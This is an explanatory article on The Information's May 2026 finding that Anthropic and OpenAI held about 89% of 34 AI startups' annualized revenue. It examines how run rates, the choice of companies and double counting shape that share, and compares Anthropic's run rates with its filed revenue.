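# Anthropic and OpenAI's 89% Share of AI Startup Revenue: The Information's May 2026 Analysis

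## What The Information reported in May 2026

On 17 May 2026, the technology news outlet The Information reported that Anthropic and OpenAI took in about 89% of the combined revenue of 34 leading AI startups. The two American companies train large AI models and sell access to them. Amir Efrati and Stephanie Palazzolo wrote the article, "Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%", for the outlet's Sunday Insights column.

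Both companies were private at the time and did not publish regular accounts, so outsiders had to piece together their revenue from announcements and leaks. Anthropic went public in November 2026, according to Buchanan's *The Top Private AI-Native Companies Are Worth Over $3.5+ Trillion Combined* (2026). Efrati and Palazzolo used The Information's Generative AI Database, which covers more than 700 software and services companies, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. The outlet had used the same database for earlier counts. A year before, it reported that startups selling AI models or apps had passed $15 billion in annualized revenue, with OpenAI at $10 billion and Anthropic at $3 billion.

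### The findings

Annualized revenue, the measure behind all these figures, is a company's revenue over a recent short period, usually a month, multiplied up to a year. It is a rate, and a company with $12 billion of it may never have earned $12 billion in any twelve months. On that measure the findings, as the opening paragraph in The Information and the longer account in MediaPost give them, were these:

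- The 34 startups together were bringing in nearly $80 billion a year, which works out at $6.6 billion a month. The money came from sales of AI apps and of access to the underlying models.
- The total had grown 112% in six months.
- Anthropic and OpenAI took about 89% of it, which was 4.5 percentage points more than their share of the same group six months earlier.
- Anthropic alone had about half the total. It had recently passed OpenAI on the strength of its AI for coding and other white-collar work.
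- Both leaders' figures are somewhat inflated, because each company passes a material part of its revenue to business partners: Anthropic to cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, OpenAI to Microsoft.
- Since December, the search company Perplexity, the voice company ElevenLabs and the coding company Cognition had each passed $500 million, a level that Cursor, another coding company, had already reached.

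An 89% share works out to about $70 billion for the two leaders and about $9 billion for the other 32 companies. If Anthropic's half of the overall total was $40 billion, OpenAI had a little over $30 billion. Other reporting from the same weeks fits this split. In late May, DigitalToday, a Korean technology outlet, put Anthropic at about $45 billion and OpenAI at just over $30 billion. On 26 May, Efrati and Sri Muppidi wrote in The Information that Anthropic was probably generating at least 35% more revenue than OpenAI.

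The figure for Anthropic may already have been low when it was published. At the end of the month, Anthropic wrote in its fundraising announcement that its annualized revenue had crossed $47 billion "earlier this month", a line highlighted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Efrati and Palazzolo were presumably working from a slightly older number, and at Anthropic's growth rate a few weeks can change the figure by billions of dollars. The May amounts are now well out of date. *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put OpenAI above $40 billion in August and cited reports that Anthropic had reached $65 billion by the end of July.

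### The paywall and the retellings

Only the opening paragraph of The Information's article is free to read, so most people know the findings from other outlets' coverage. MediaPost, an advertising trade publication, has the fullest account and quotes the sentence about Anthropic's half directly. Chi-gyu Hwang, a reporter at DigitalToday, is the most careful about which companies are counted. The count includes model makers and startups building applications on models, but excludes firms that rent out AI chips and listed companies such as Google and Microsoft. The Decoder's shorter *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* is the only one of these accounts to report that the two leaders together burn more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training. MT Newswires' *OpenAI, Anthropic's Share of AI Startup Revenues Grows to 89%* (2026), a short wire item from the Monday morning, adds that neither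 company immediately responded to a request for comment.

Palazzolo, who co-wrote the analysis, repeated the 112%, 89% and 4.5-point figures on the outlet's daily programme on 18 May, in The Information's *BlackRock Weighs $10B Investment in SpaceX IPO, Microsoft’s GitHub Alarm* (2026). She cautioned that some of the money is counted twice, once as a smaller startup's revenue and again as the model company's, because many of the smaller startups are customers of the two leaders.

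These accounts agree with one another and with Palazzolo on the main numbers, but less so on the surrounding details. Hwang and The Decoder say OpenAI gives Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, whereas MediaPost describes the 20% share as past and reports a renegotiated deal with a possible cap. Hwang and The Decoder also list Sequoia Capital, a large venture capital firm, among the investors who expect most of the value in AI to end up with the model companies. MediaPost cites Sequoia's principles for nearly the opposite view, that the value lies in applications and that models will become a commodity. The disagreement about Sequoia doesn't affect the revenue figures, but it is a reason not to rely on any single retelling for more than the numbers.

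The 112% growth was over six months. Over a year, the total grew more than fivefold, from the $15 billion that the same database showed for May 2025. The Decoder makes a small error in describing the startups' nearly $80 billion as "annual revenue", where Efrati and Palazzolo wrote "annualized".

### What Anthropic and OpenAI sell

OpenAI, founded in 2015, is best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Most of its revenue comes from consumer subscriptions, according to *How Anthropic Surpassed OpenAI in Revenue, and What It Means*, a blog post by the software vendor Arcade. Arcade also counts 9 million paying business users and says that 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, the vast majority of them without paying.

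Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and its models are called Claude. AlgeriaTech's *A Revenue Gap That Closed Faster Than Anyone Modeled* reports that businesses account for roughly 80% of the company's revenue. The same article puts the annualized revenue of Claude Code, the coding tool Anthropic launched publicly in May 2025, at $2.5 billion by February 2026, when the whole company's was $14 billion. So the product people usually credit for Anthropic's rise brought in under a fifth of its revenue that month. Coding's total share is larger, because other firms' coding products also run on Anthropic's models. DigitalToday reported that Cursor, for example, pays usage fees to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

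The two companies charge in broadly the same ways. A subscription costs a set amount per person per month. Companies that build a model into their own software use the API, which lets one program call another, and pay by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A law firm that runs a 75,000-word case file through a model therefore pays for about 100,000 tokens of input, plus the tokens in its reply. Coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and edit software on a user's instructions, are available both ways. They process far more text than a chat does, because they read existing code, make a change, run it, read the result and try again.

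The difference between subscriptions and token charges matters when judging a revenue figure, because most subscribers in May will still be subscribers in June, while a bill for tokens can double or halve. In the same week as the 89% article, The Information reported that Anthropic customers such as PagerDuty and ServiceNow could not predict what they would pay that year, and that ServiceNow had already used up its full-year budget for Anthropic's tools. That spending raised Anthropic's revenue in the spring, but such customers may not spend as much in the autumn, and multiplying one month's revenue by twelve assumes that they will.

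### The revenue terms

Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, defines annualized revenue, also called run rate, as "loosely speaking" the last month's revenue multiplied by 12, and complained in April that investors need something better. By this definition, a startup that sells $10 million of its product in May has annualized revenue of $120 million. OpenAI instead multiplies revenue from a four-week period by 13, according to *Anthropic’s Revenue Math Comes Into Focus* (2026), a newsletter that Muppidi wrote for The Information. This has a small advantage because calendar months vary in length. Twelve Februaries make a year of 336 days and twelve Mays make one of 372, while thirteen four-week periods total 364 days.

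Recognized revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. Suppose the same startup sold $2 million in January and added $2 million every month to reach its $10 million in May. Its recognized revenue for the five months is $30 million. If sales then stay at $10 million a month until December, it will book $100 million for the year, less than the $120 million annualized figure. If they keep climbing by $2 million a month, it will book $156 million. An annualized figure can therefore be too high or too low, and the error is likely to be larger when sales are changing faster. Recognized revenue is available later but is less open to dispute. *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in August that Anthropic's actual sales exceeded OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, which confirmed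 the order that Efrati and Palazzolo had reported in May.

Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, should be narrower than either, because it counts only the yearly value of subscriptions and similar sales that repeat. If $6 million of the startup's $10 million came from subscriptions and the rest from one-off projects, its ARR is $72 million. In practice, startups and reporters use ARR and run rate interchangeably. On the programme where Palazzolo presented her findings, an executive of the AI company Genspark gave its "annual run rate" as $250 million. A few minutes later the host called the same figure "annual recurring revenue", and the executive did not correct the host. Hwang likewise uses ARR numbers to support the annualized figures for Perplexity and ElevenLabs. When a startup announces its ARR, readers therefore cannot assume that the figure excludes sales that may not repeat.

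The last distinction is between gross and net revenue, which matters when a company sells through a partner. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. If the provider keeps $20, gross revenue is the full $100, with the $20 listed as an expense, and net revenue is the $80 the seller keeps. The profit is the same either way, but a company that reports gross revenue looks 25% bigger. Accounting rules limit the choice. A company books the gross price if it is the principal, meaning it controls what the customer is buying, and only its own fee if it is the agent, meaning it arranges the sale for someone else. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the test is who really controls the client relationship and is ultimately responsible for delivering the product.

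Anthropic regards itself as the principal when it sells through cloud companies, so it reports the gross amount. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. In April 2026, this difference made it unclear which company had more revenue. Peers took Anthropic's newly announced $30 billion, against OpenAI's $2 billion a month, as a sign that Anthropic had moved ahead. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it*, accounted for the different treatment of cloud sales and concluded that Anthropic probably had not.

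## How the 89% share is built

The 89% share is the annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI divided by the revenue of all 34 startups The Information chose to include. Including different companies would change the share far more than an error in the two leaders' revenue would. If their revenue had been $5 billion higher in May, the share would have gone from 89% to 89.6%.

### Who is in the count

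The Information launched its Generative AI Database on 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. By that autumn it held 101 companies. Reporters recorded each company's backers and revenue, and which cloud provider and AI model it used, Akash Pasricha explained in The Information at the time. The 101 companies had raised $23.5 billion, more than $16 billion of which went to OpenAI and Anthropic, so investors had picked the same two leaders well before customers did.

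The database has since grown to more than 700 companies, and the 89% figure excludes about 670 of them. Most are presumably small, but if they averaged $5 million in annual revenue (an assumption, for scale only), they would add $3.3 billion to the total and lower the leaders' share to about 85%.

The Information has good reason to exclude startups that rent out AI chips. Their customers include the model companies, so including them would count some revenue twice, first when a model company earns it and again when that company spends it on renting chips.

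The rule against listed companies removes some very large sellers. MediaPost lists the main ones:

- Microsoft has made at least $6 billion from apps sold under its Copilot brand. They run partly on OpenAI's models, which Microsoft uses for free.
- Google sells its Gemini models directly and as features in its business software. AI answers also seem to have helped its search engine, and so its advertising, though nobody outside Google can say by how much.
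- About a dozen makers of business software, Salesforce and ServiceNow among them, are together on track to sell billions of dollars a year of AI features and agents.

Adding only Microsoft's $6 billion to the total would lower the leaders' share from 89% to 83%, and each further billion would lower it by roughly another percentage point. This estimate is rough because MediaPost describes the $6 billion as actual revenue, while the startups' figures are annualized. Microsoft's current annualized revenue is probably higher.

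Leaving out public companies also makes the leaders' share look higher when more of their customers are public, because the total includes what those customers pay for models but not what they earn from products built on them. Salesforce and ServiceNow, for example, buy from Anthropic and OpenAI partly to power the products they sell. If a public software company pays Anthropic $40 million for the models behind a feature that brings in $100 million, The Information's total rises by $40 million, all of it Anthropic's. If a private startup did the same business, the total would rise by $140 million, with $100 million of it counted as the startup's.

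### The leaders' share of the whole market

A much wider denominator comes from Exponential View, a research firm founded by the investor and writer Azeem Azhar. You and Bye cite it as putting the whole generative AI market at close to $200 billion a year. Bloomberg News' *AI sales start to justify data-center spending boom, report says* (2026) reports that the firm tracked spending across more than 1,000 companies, using filings, executives' statements, press reports and cloud providers' disclosures. Azhar said in a podcast interview, published as Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the twelve months to June 2026, and that their June spending, annualized, came to $175 billion.

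The late-August article by You and Bye links to the same report, so its "approaching $200B/year" looks like June's $175 billion rounded up generously, not a newer measurement. Dividing the leaders' $71 billion from mid-May by $200 billion gives 36%, which is too low because the two numbers come from different months and the market was growing very fast.

A fairer comparison would use June revenue for both the leaders and the whole market. The leaders' figures from late May, $47 billion and just over $30 billion, add up to 44% of Exponential View's June total. You and Bye's $105 billion for August would be 60% of it. The leaders' June revenue was between those two amounts, so their share of the whole market was probably about half.

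Azhar told Excess Returns that his total includes what OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs pay cloud companies for the capacity to train new models. Investors fund part of that spending, and none of it is a purchase of an AI product. Excluding it would make the total smaller and the leaders' share higher. The estimate is also modeled largely from press reports and leaks, and Azhar acknowledged that much of it isn't backed by audited accounts. He said the firm's earlier forecasts for June 2026 were too low, largely because Anthropic did so well.

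Other totals cover even more. Dubach, in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, compared four widely cited figures for 2025 and found a fortyfold spread. The venture firm Menlo Ventures put American businesses' spending on generative AI at $37 billion. Adding up the run rates that vendors had disclosed gave $100 billion to $135 billion worldwide. The research firm IDC's total was $307 billion, and its competitor Gartner's was $1.478 trillion, which included hardware as well as software. By You and Bye's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of $30 billion at the end of 2025, or 2% of Gartner's total. That share is arithmetically as correct as the 89%, but it isn't a useful measure of the two companies' position.

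Exponential View found that token use is far less concentrated than revenue, according to *The Shape of The AI Economy*, Business Engineer's newsletter summary of the study. The reason is the spread of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which anyone can download and run. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together supplied 72% of the tokens in June 2025 and 33% a year later, Bloomberg News reported. OpenRouter's users like to compare models and prices, so they are a poor sample of the whole market. Still, the leaders' share of revenue can rise while their share of tokens falls, as long as customers keep paying them much more per token.

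### Six months of growth

The Information's own comparison avoids most of these difficulties because it covers the same 34 companies at two dates six months apart. Their total grew 112% to about $80 billion, so the earlier total was about $37.7 billion (80 ÷ 2.12). The leaders' share was 84.5% then, 4.5 points lower.

| | Six months earlier | May 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 startups | $37.7 billion | $80.0 billion | 112% |
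| Anthropic and OpenAI | $31.9 billion | $71.2 billion | 123% |
| The other 32 companies | $5.8 billion | $8.8 billion | 50% |

The other 32 companies lost share even though their combined revenue grew 50% in six months, a pace that would more than double it in a year. You and Bye note that growth above 100% a year is extremely rare for a technology company with over $1 billion in revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI were growing fast enough to reach five times their size in a year, and they accounted for 93% of the revenue that the 34 startups added. The others would have needed $12.4 billion by May to keep their earlier share, $3.6 billion more than they had.

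Rounding in the published figures makes little difference. "Nearly $80 billion" might be $79.2 billion, which is twelve times the $6.6 billion a month that the article also gives. In that case the leaders had $70.5 billion and the others $8.7 billion, and the growth rates stay exactly where they were. They don't depend on the total at all. The growth of any part of the group equals the growth of the whole multiplied by the change in that part's share:

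- Anthropic and OpenAI: 2.12 × (89 ÷ 84.5) = 2.23, or growth of 123%.
- The other 32 companies: 2.12 × (11 ÷ 15.5) = 1.50, or growth of 50%.

Rounding in the percentages is much too small to explain the gap between the leaders' growth and the others'. If the true share was anywhere from 88.5% to 89.5%, and the 4.5 points and the 112% were rounded in the same way, the leaders grew 123% or 124% and the others grew between 48% and 53%.

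The starting date is less certain. Six months before 17 May 2026 is mid-November 2025, when the reconstruction gives the two leaders $31.9 billion. You and Bye put them at about $30 billion at the end of December, and since both companies were growing quickly, they should have been well under that in November. The earlier figures most likely date from around the turn of the year, which would also fit the article's remark that three startups had passed $500 million "since December". If so, the growth took closer to five months than six, and every rate in the table slightly understates how fast revenue grew.

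The choice of companies also affects the comparison. Using the same companies at both dates is better than comparing two different lists, but The Information chose its leading startups when it already had May's results. A company that was doing well in November and then shrank or was sold to a larger firm would not be on the list, so its decline would not show up in the 50%. A startup that grew from almost nothing in the spring would be included with its full growth. This probably overstates the growth of the other 32 companies somewhat, but it can't overstate that of Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have been on any list at either date.

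### Money that appears twice

The two parts of the total also overlap, as Palazzolo cautioned. Most AI applications use the leaders' models at least in part, according to Hwang, so the overlap affects more than a few startups.

Business Engineer retells a numerical example from Exponential View's study. Of every $100 a customer pays Cursor, about $60 goes to Anthropic or OpenAI, which then pay about $30 to the cloud companies that run the models. The three sets of sales add up to $190, although the customer spent only $100. The Information leaves cloud companies out of its group, so the same purchase adds $160 to its total.

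Nobody has published how much the other 32 companies pay the two leaders in total. If, for example, they paid $4.4 billion, half of their $8.8 billion in revenue, then customers outside the group paid $75.6 billion, not $80 billion. The leaders' share of the $75.6 billion depends on whether the $4.4 billion is subtracted from their revenue or from that of the other 32.

Subtracting the $4.4 billion in fees from the leaders' revenue leaves them with $66.8 billion and the app startups with their full $8.8 billion, so the leaders' share is 88.4%. This shows which companies customers pay. Subtracting the fees from the app startups' revenue instead leaves them with $4.4 billion and the leaders with their full $71.2 billion, a 94.2% share. This comes closer to showing who ends up with the money.

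| Leaders' share, if fees are half of the others' revenue | Six months earlier | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, with the overlap | 84.5% | 89.0% | +4.5 points |
| Fees taken off the leaders | 83.2% | 88.4% | +5.2 points |
| Fees taken off the app startups | 91.6% | 94.2% | +2.6 points |

Removing $4.4 billion from the leaders' revenue barely changes their share, because they already have nine-tenths of the total and the same amount is removed from that total too. The same adjustment affects the app startups much more, because $4.4 billion is half of their sales. The leaders' share rose over the six months on all three measures.

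Half is probably too high for the group as a whole. Cursor's 60% is plausible for a coding tool that sends large amounts of text to a model, but Midjourney, which makes images, and Suno, which makes music, have their own models. Other startups buy some of their model access from Google or run open-weight models. If the fees came to a quarter of the others' revenue, the leaders' share would be 88.7% by the first method and 91.5% by the second. At Cursor's 60%, it would be 88.2% or 95.3%. The double counting therefore inflates the $80 billion by a few billion dollars but hardly inflates the 89%. As a measure of who keeps the money, the published share is too low.

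That last conclusion holds only if the fees between startups are the only deductions. The leaders also have large bills, which Exponential View subtracts too. In its Cursor example, the app startup keeps $40, the model company $30 and the cloud company $30. Across the whole industry, the cloud companies' share is far bigger. DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* gives the firm's split of the $30 billion that customers paid in the first quarter of 2026: $22.5 billion went to data center operators, $5 billion to model companies and $2.5 billion to app providers. Business Engineer gives slightly different percentages from the same study, with 82% for hosting, 11% for models and 7% for apps.

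By these figures, the model companies kept between 61% and 67% of what was left after data center costs. That doesn't show that the leaders' dominance mostly disappears once costs are paid, because the categories don't match those behind the 89% closely enough. DeLong's model companies include Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Azhar also told Excess Returns that OpenAI works in both layers, with ChatGPT belonging among the applications, so some of the app providers' money is presumably OpenAI's. The split does show that the two companies soon pay most of the revenue in the 89% to whoever runs the computers.

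### Earlier editions of the count

The May 2026 article was at least the fourth time in a year that The Information had added up the revenue of AI startups. Set side by side, the editions show a share that dipped and recovered:

| Date of figures | Total | Leaders' share | Leaders | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | just over $15 billion | about 87% | $13 billion | about $2 billion |
| August 2025 | $18.5 billion | 88% | $16.3 billion | $2.2 billion |
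| Turn of 2025–26 | $37.7 billion | 84.5% | $31.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| May 2026 | nearly $80 billion | 89% | $71.2 billion | $8.8 billion |

The first row comes from The Information's June 2025 article, which did not give a combined share. The 87% figure is $13 billion divided by $15 billion. Since the total had "passed" $15 billion, the true share may be a point or two lower.

The August total is in the headline of Efrati (2025), *'AI Native' Apps' $18.5 Billion Annualized Revenues Rebut MIT's Skeptical Study*. The August share is in *Introducing the 2025 Intelligent Applications 40* (2025), an annual ranking of AI startups by the venture capital firm Madrona. It refers to an analysis of 18 companies with more than $50 million in annualized revenue each. Madrona doesn't say whose analysis it was, but the total is the same $18.5 billion, so it is almost certainly Efrati's.

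Some of the inputs may have been out of date. You and Bye put OpenAI's revenue at $13 billion that August, which would leave Anthropic only $3.3 billion of the two companies' $16.3 billion, barely more than it had in May. If the two companies actually had $2 billion more, their share was already 89% that August.

DigitalToday reported the edition in the third row without an exact date, but it refers to 2025 as last year and quotes a revenue figure from the end of December, which places it in early 2026. It says that OpenAI and Anthropic made up nearly 85% "of the top 10 AI-native companies", and that the top ten made up 94% of the whole group. Taken literally, this would give the two leaders 85% of 94%, or about 80% of the group's revenue. The May article suggests that the 85% was instead their share of the whole group, because it puts their share of all 34 companies' revenue six months earlier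 at 84.5%. The table therefore uses the amounts worked out from the May article. On that reading, the eight other companies in the top ten (Cursor, Cognition, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, Lovable, Suno, xAI and Perplexity) had a little over 9% of the total, and everyone else shared the remaining 6%.

The leaders' share fell by about three points in the second half of 2025 and then rose by 4.5. The rise is more reliable because it compares the same companies at both dates, while the fall compares different lists. The August list had 18 companies, and many more became large enough to include over the following months. DigitalToday says 13 app developers passed $100 million in annualized revenue within half a year. Each added company raises the others' total, whether its revenue is new or The Information had previously left it out. The others' revenue rose from $2.2 billion to $5.8 billion between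 the two editions, and it is impossible to tell how much of that came from growth and how much from the longer list.

The same doubt applies to any comparison across the full year. From May 2025 to May 2026, the leaders' revenue grew about 5.5-fold and the others' about 4.4-fold, or perhaps 3.5-fold if the first total was closer to $15.5 billion. The leaders' share rose by only two or three points over those twelve months. A good part of the rise to 89% made up for the earlier dip, so a reader who saw only the May 2026 headline could wrongly conclude that the leaders had been pulling steadily ahead.

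The combined share also hides the fact that Anthropic overtook OpenAI. In May 2025 OpenAI had 67% of the total and Anthropic 20%. A year later Anthropic had about 50% and OpenAI about 39%. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage share, so one dominant company counts for more than two equal ones with the same combined share. The two leaders contributed about 4,840 points to the index in May 2025 and about 4,020 in May 2026. The other companies have little effect on the index, since even a single company with all of the remaining 11% would add just 121 points. By this measure the group became less concentrated even though the two leaders' combined share rose, because revenue was split more evenly between them.

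### What Anthropic's listing does to the series

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic is now a public company that earns its revenue from AI applications and from models it developed itself, which closely matches MediaPost's description of the companies that the analysis does not cover.

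If The Information applies its rule as it stands, the next edition will exclude Anthropic, which accounts for half of the revenue in the May 2026 figures. Without Anthropic's $40 billion, the May 2026 total is $40 billion, of which OpenAI has $31.2 billion, or 78%. The May 2025 total without Anthropic is $12 billion, of which OpenAI has 83%. With Anthropic excluded, OpenAI's share therefore falls over the year and the smaller startups appear to be catching up, while the original series shows them losing share.

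The total would also no longer count Cursor's payments to Anthropic twice, because Anthropic's revenue would be outside the group, but it would still count Cursor's payments to OpenAI twice.

Anthropic isn't the first case. CBS News notes that SpaceX went public in June 2026. It had already absorbed xAI, one of the ten largest companies in the edition from the turn of the year. Other lists have the same problem. Buchanan points out that the venture firm Bessemer included Anthropic in its ranking of the top 100 private AI companies, published a week before the listing.

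The simplest fix would be to define the group by what a company does and when it started, not by who owns its shares. The Information's 2025 editions already called these companies "AI native", a label that fits Anthropic equally well before and after its listing. Microsoft and Google would stay out because both were selling other products long before they sold AI. SpaceX would be harder to handle because someone would have to separate xAI's sales from the rest of the company's.

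## How annualized revenue compares with audited revenue

Readers can now check half of the revenue in the May count against Anthropic's own accounts. On 26 October 2026 the company published its S-1, the registration document US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The filing gives revenue of $386 million for 2024 and $4.585 billion for 2025, a twelvefold rise that PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) had described a month earlier. An amendment on 2 November added figures for the third quarter of 2026. The filed revenue closely matches the run rates Anthropic had announced, but contracts commit customers to paying only a small part of that amount in future.

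### How Anthropic calculates its run rate

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplying one month of subscription revenue by 12, and adding the results, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted by Willison (2026). The column relies on an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) gives a simpler version that multiplies the last 28 days of all revenue by 13, which makes little difference to the result.

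Like OpenAI's four-week period, the 28-day window evens out the differences between calendar months, which can have anywhere from 20 to 23 weekdays.

Anthropic's latest annualized revenue figure is about $81 billion as of 31 October, from a further filing covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If pay-by-use sales made up 79% of it, as they did of revenue over the first nine months of the year, the figure is based on about $4.9 billion of pay-by-use sales over 28 days and $1.4 billion of subscription sales over a month, and the other $75 billion or so is extrapolated.

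### Why the run rate exceeds a year's revenue

Anthropic said its run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and its revenue for the year was 51% of that. The figures are compatible because a year's revenue equals the average run rate over that year, and the year-end rate was the highest.

The gap between annualized and audited revenue depends on how fast a company grows. If revenue rises by a steady percentage and ends the year *g* times as large as it began, the year's revenue equals annualized revenue at year-end multiplied by (1 − 1/*g*) ÷ ln *g*, where ln is the natural logarithm.

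| Growth over the year | Year's revenue as a share of the final run rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 82% |
| 2 times | 72% |
| 5 times | 50% |
| 9 times | 40% |

*Anthropic Revenue Hit 14 Billion Run Rate by February 2026* (Walker, 2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at $1 billion in January 2025, so it grew about ninefold over the year. Steady growth would have produced revenue of $3.6 billion. Anthropic earned more than that because its run rate grew faster in the first half, reaching $4 billion by July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Applying the formula to each half separately gives $1.1 billion and then $3.1 billion, while the filed figures are about $1.2 billion and $3.4 billion. The announced run rates therefore slightly understated Anthropic's revenue, if anything, partly because a figure based on the last 28 days reflects a growing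 business as it was about two weeks earlier.

The $9 billion run rate was far too low as a forecast. Anthropic booked $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026, so its revenue for the year must have passed $9 billion some time in May. While a company is growing this fast, its run rate is above the past year's revenue but below the next year's.

Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to June 2026 was $19.7 billion, about 42% of the $47 billion run rate it announced in May.

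The choice of measure also affects the 89% share slightly. Faster-growing companies have a larger share of run rate than of revenue earned over a period, and the two leaders grew 123% over the six months The Information compared, while the other 32 companies grew 50%. If both groups grew steadily, the leaders earned about $24.5 billion during those six months and the others about $3.6 billion. The leaders' share of earned revenue would then be 87%, two points below their share of the run rate.

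### The test against filed revenue

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists the filed revenue for each quarter of 2026 in its profile *Anthropic*. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is full-year revenue minus revenue for the first nine months. The table's run rates come from Anthropic's announcements and filings, except for July's, which Cyprus Mail's *anthropic revenue run rate tops 65 billion source says* (2026) attributes to a person familiar with the matter.

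| Quarter | Filed revenue | Multiplied by four | Run rates given for the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.040 billion | $8.2 billion | about $9 billion at the end of December |
| Q1 2026 | $4.731 billion | $18.9 billion | $14 billion in mid-February |
| Q2 2026 | $11.555 billion | $46.2 billion | $30 billion in early April, $47 billion in May |
| Q3 2026 | $16.956 billion | $67.8 billion | $65 billion at the end of July, about $71 billion at the end of September |

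A quarter's revenue multiplied by four should be close to the run rate in the middle of that quarter. For the May count, the relevant quarter is the second, whose midpoint fell a day or two before The Information published. Four times the revenue Anthropic filed for that quarter is $46.2 billion, within 2% of the $47 billion run rate the company said it had crossed that month. On 1 June, SiliconANGLE (2026) divided the $47 billion by four and got $11.75 billion a quarter, only $195 million more than Anthropic later filed.

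The first-quarter figures match less closely. February's $14 billion run rate is well below $18.9 billion, but the run rate then more than doubled in under two months, and a strong March raised the quarter's average. The July and September run rates average $68 billion, or $17 billion a quarter, almost exactly the filed third-quarter figure.

The May count's figure for Anthropic, roughly $40 billion, is 13% below the filed second-quarter pace of $46.2 billion. The gap is consistent with the figure being about two weeks old. If Anthropic's annualized revenue rose steadily from $30 billion on 6 April to $47 billion in mid-May, it would have passed $40 billion around the start of May. Using $46.2 billion instead raises the total for the 34 startups to about $86 billion, Anthropic's share to 54%, and Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share to just under 90%.

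Leaks about past quarters were accurate too. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) cited a preliminary second-quarter revenue figure of more than $11.5 billion, from documents seen by Bloomberg. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, gave a third-quarter figure less than 1% below the filed figure. Forecasts were less accurate. The Next Web reported that Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and a run rate above $50 billion by the end of July. Anthropic beat the revenue forecast by 6% and the run-rate forecast by up to 30%.

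These comparisons cover only Anthropic and rely on its own accounting, which records sales through cloud companies at the full price. OpenAI's figures have not been tested in the same way. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing and has indicated that its shares will probably start trading in 2027, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

### Which figures are audited

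US securities rules require audited annual accounts in an S-1 but accept unaudited figures for the quarters since the last full year. Anthropic's audited revenue is therefore $386 million for 2024 and $4.585 billion for 2025. The 2026 quarterly figures come from the company, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) describes the third-quarter results as unaudited. Those quarters total $33.2 billion, nearly seven times the two audited years combined. The first audited revenue covering May 2026 should appear in the full-year accounts in early 2027.

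The run rate is even further from an audited figure. No accounting standard defines it, so a company can change its formula or choose which date's figure to announce. Its inclusion in the filing doesn't mean that a regulator has checked it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

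There is still good reason to trust the 2026 quarterly figures. In June, when some people were arguing that Anthropic had made up its revenue, Evans pointed out that doing so would be securities fraud. A company preparing to sell shares has a lot to lose from misstating its results.

### The slowdown in the third quarter

Nolan (2026) reported from the amended filing, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after growing 144% in the second. Growth also slowed in dollars, with quarterly revenue rising by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

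Lower prices explain only a small part of this. Anthropic estimates that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been 52%.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts more weight on the products. He writes that users disliked several of Anthropic's models, that OpenAI released a strong model, and that the data-retention terms on Anthropic's Fable model were a problem for customers. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

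October's run rate supports his view so far. It was $10 billion higher than at the end of September, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), a brief item from a Chinese technology outlet. That is a 14% rise in one month, after a rise of about 9% over the previous two. But if summer use is seasonally weak, part of October's jump is a seasonal rebound, which the formula also multiplies by 13.

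Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its revenue will not keep growing at comparable rates and that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) quotes the passage.

### How firmly customers are committed

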